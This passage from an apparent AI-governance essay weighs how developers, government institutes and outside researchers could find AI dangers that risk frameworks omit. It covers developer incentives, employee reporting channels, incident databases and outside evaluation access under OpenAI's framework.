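Developers have to do some of the searching because only they can use their models before release and see how customers use them afterwards. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification". But a developer that finds a new danger may have to pay for safeguards or delay a product, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. Its employees may notice a danger anyway. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets employees raise concerns about violations of the framework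 or how the company applies it, but those categories may not cover a danger that the framework omits.

Government institutes are better placed to study dangers that involve classified information, such as nuclear weapons, and dangers that involve several companies' models. They could also run an incident database, since hospitals and banks may be more willing to report confidentially to a public body than to the company whose product they are complaining about.

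Outside researchers have less reason to overlook an inconvenient result, but they depend on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues learned a lot about the Hugging Face incident in six days because OpenAI let them read the agents' messages. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only in the Tracked Categories, and only when it is "available and feasible". OpenAI could extend outside evaluation to open-ended testing and let someone else choose some of the testers. If the company chose them all, it might mostly pick experts in the dangers already on its list.
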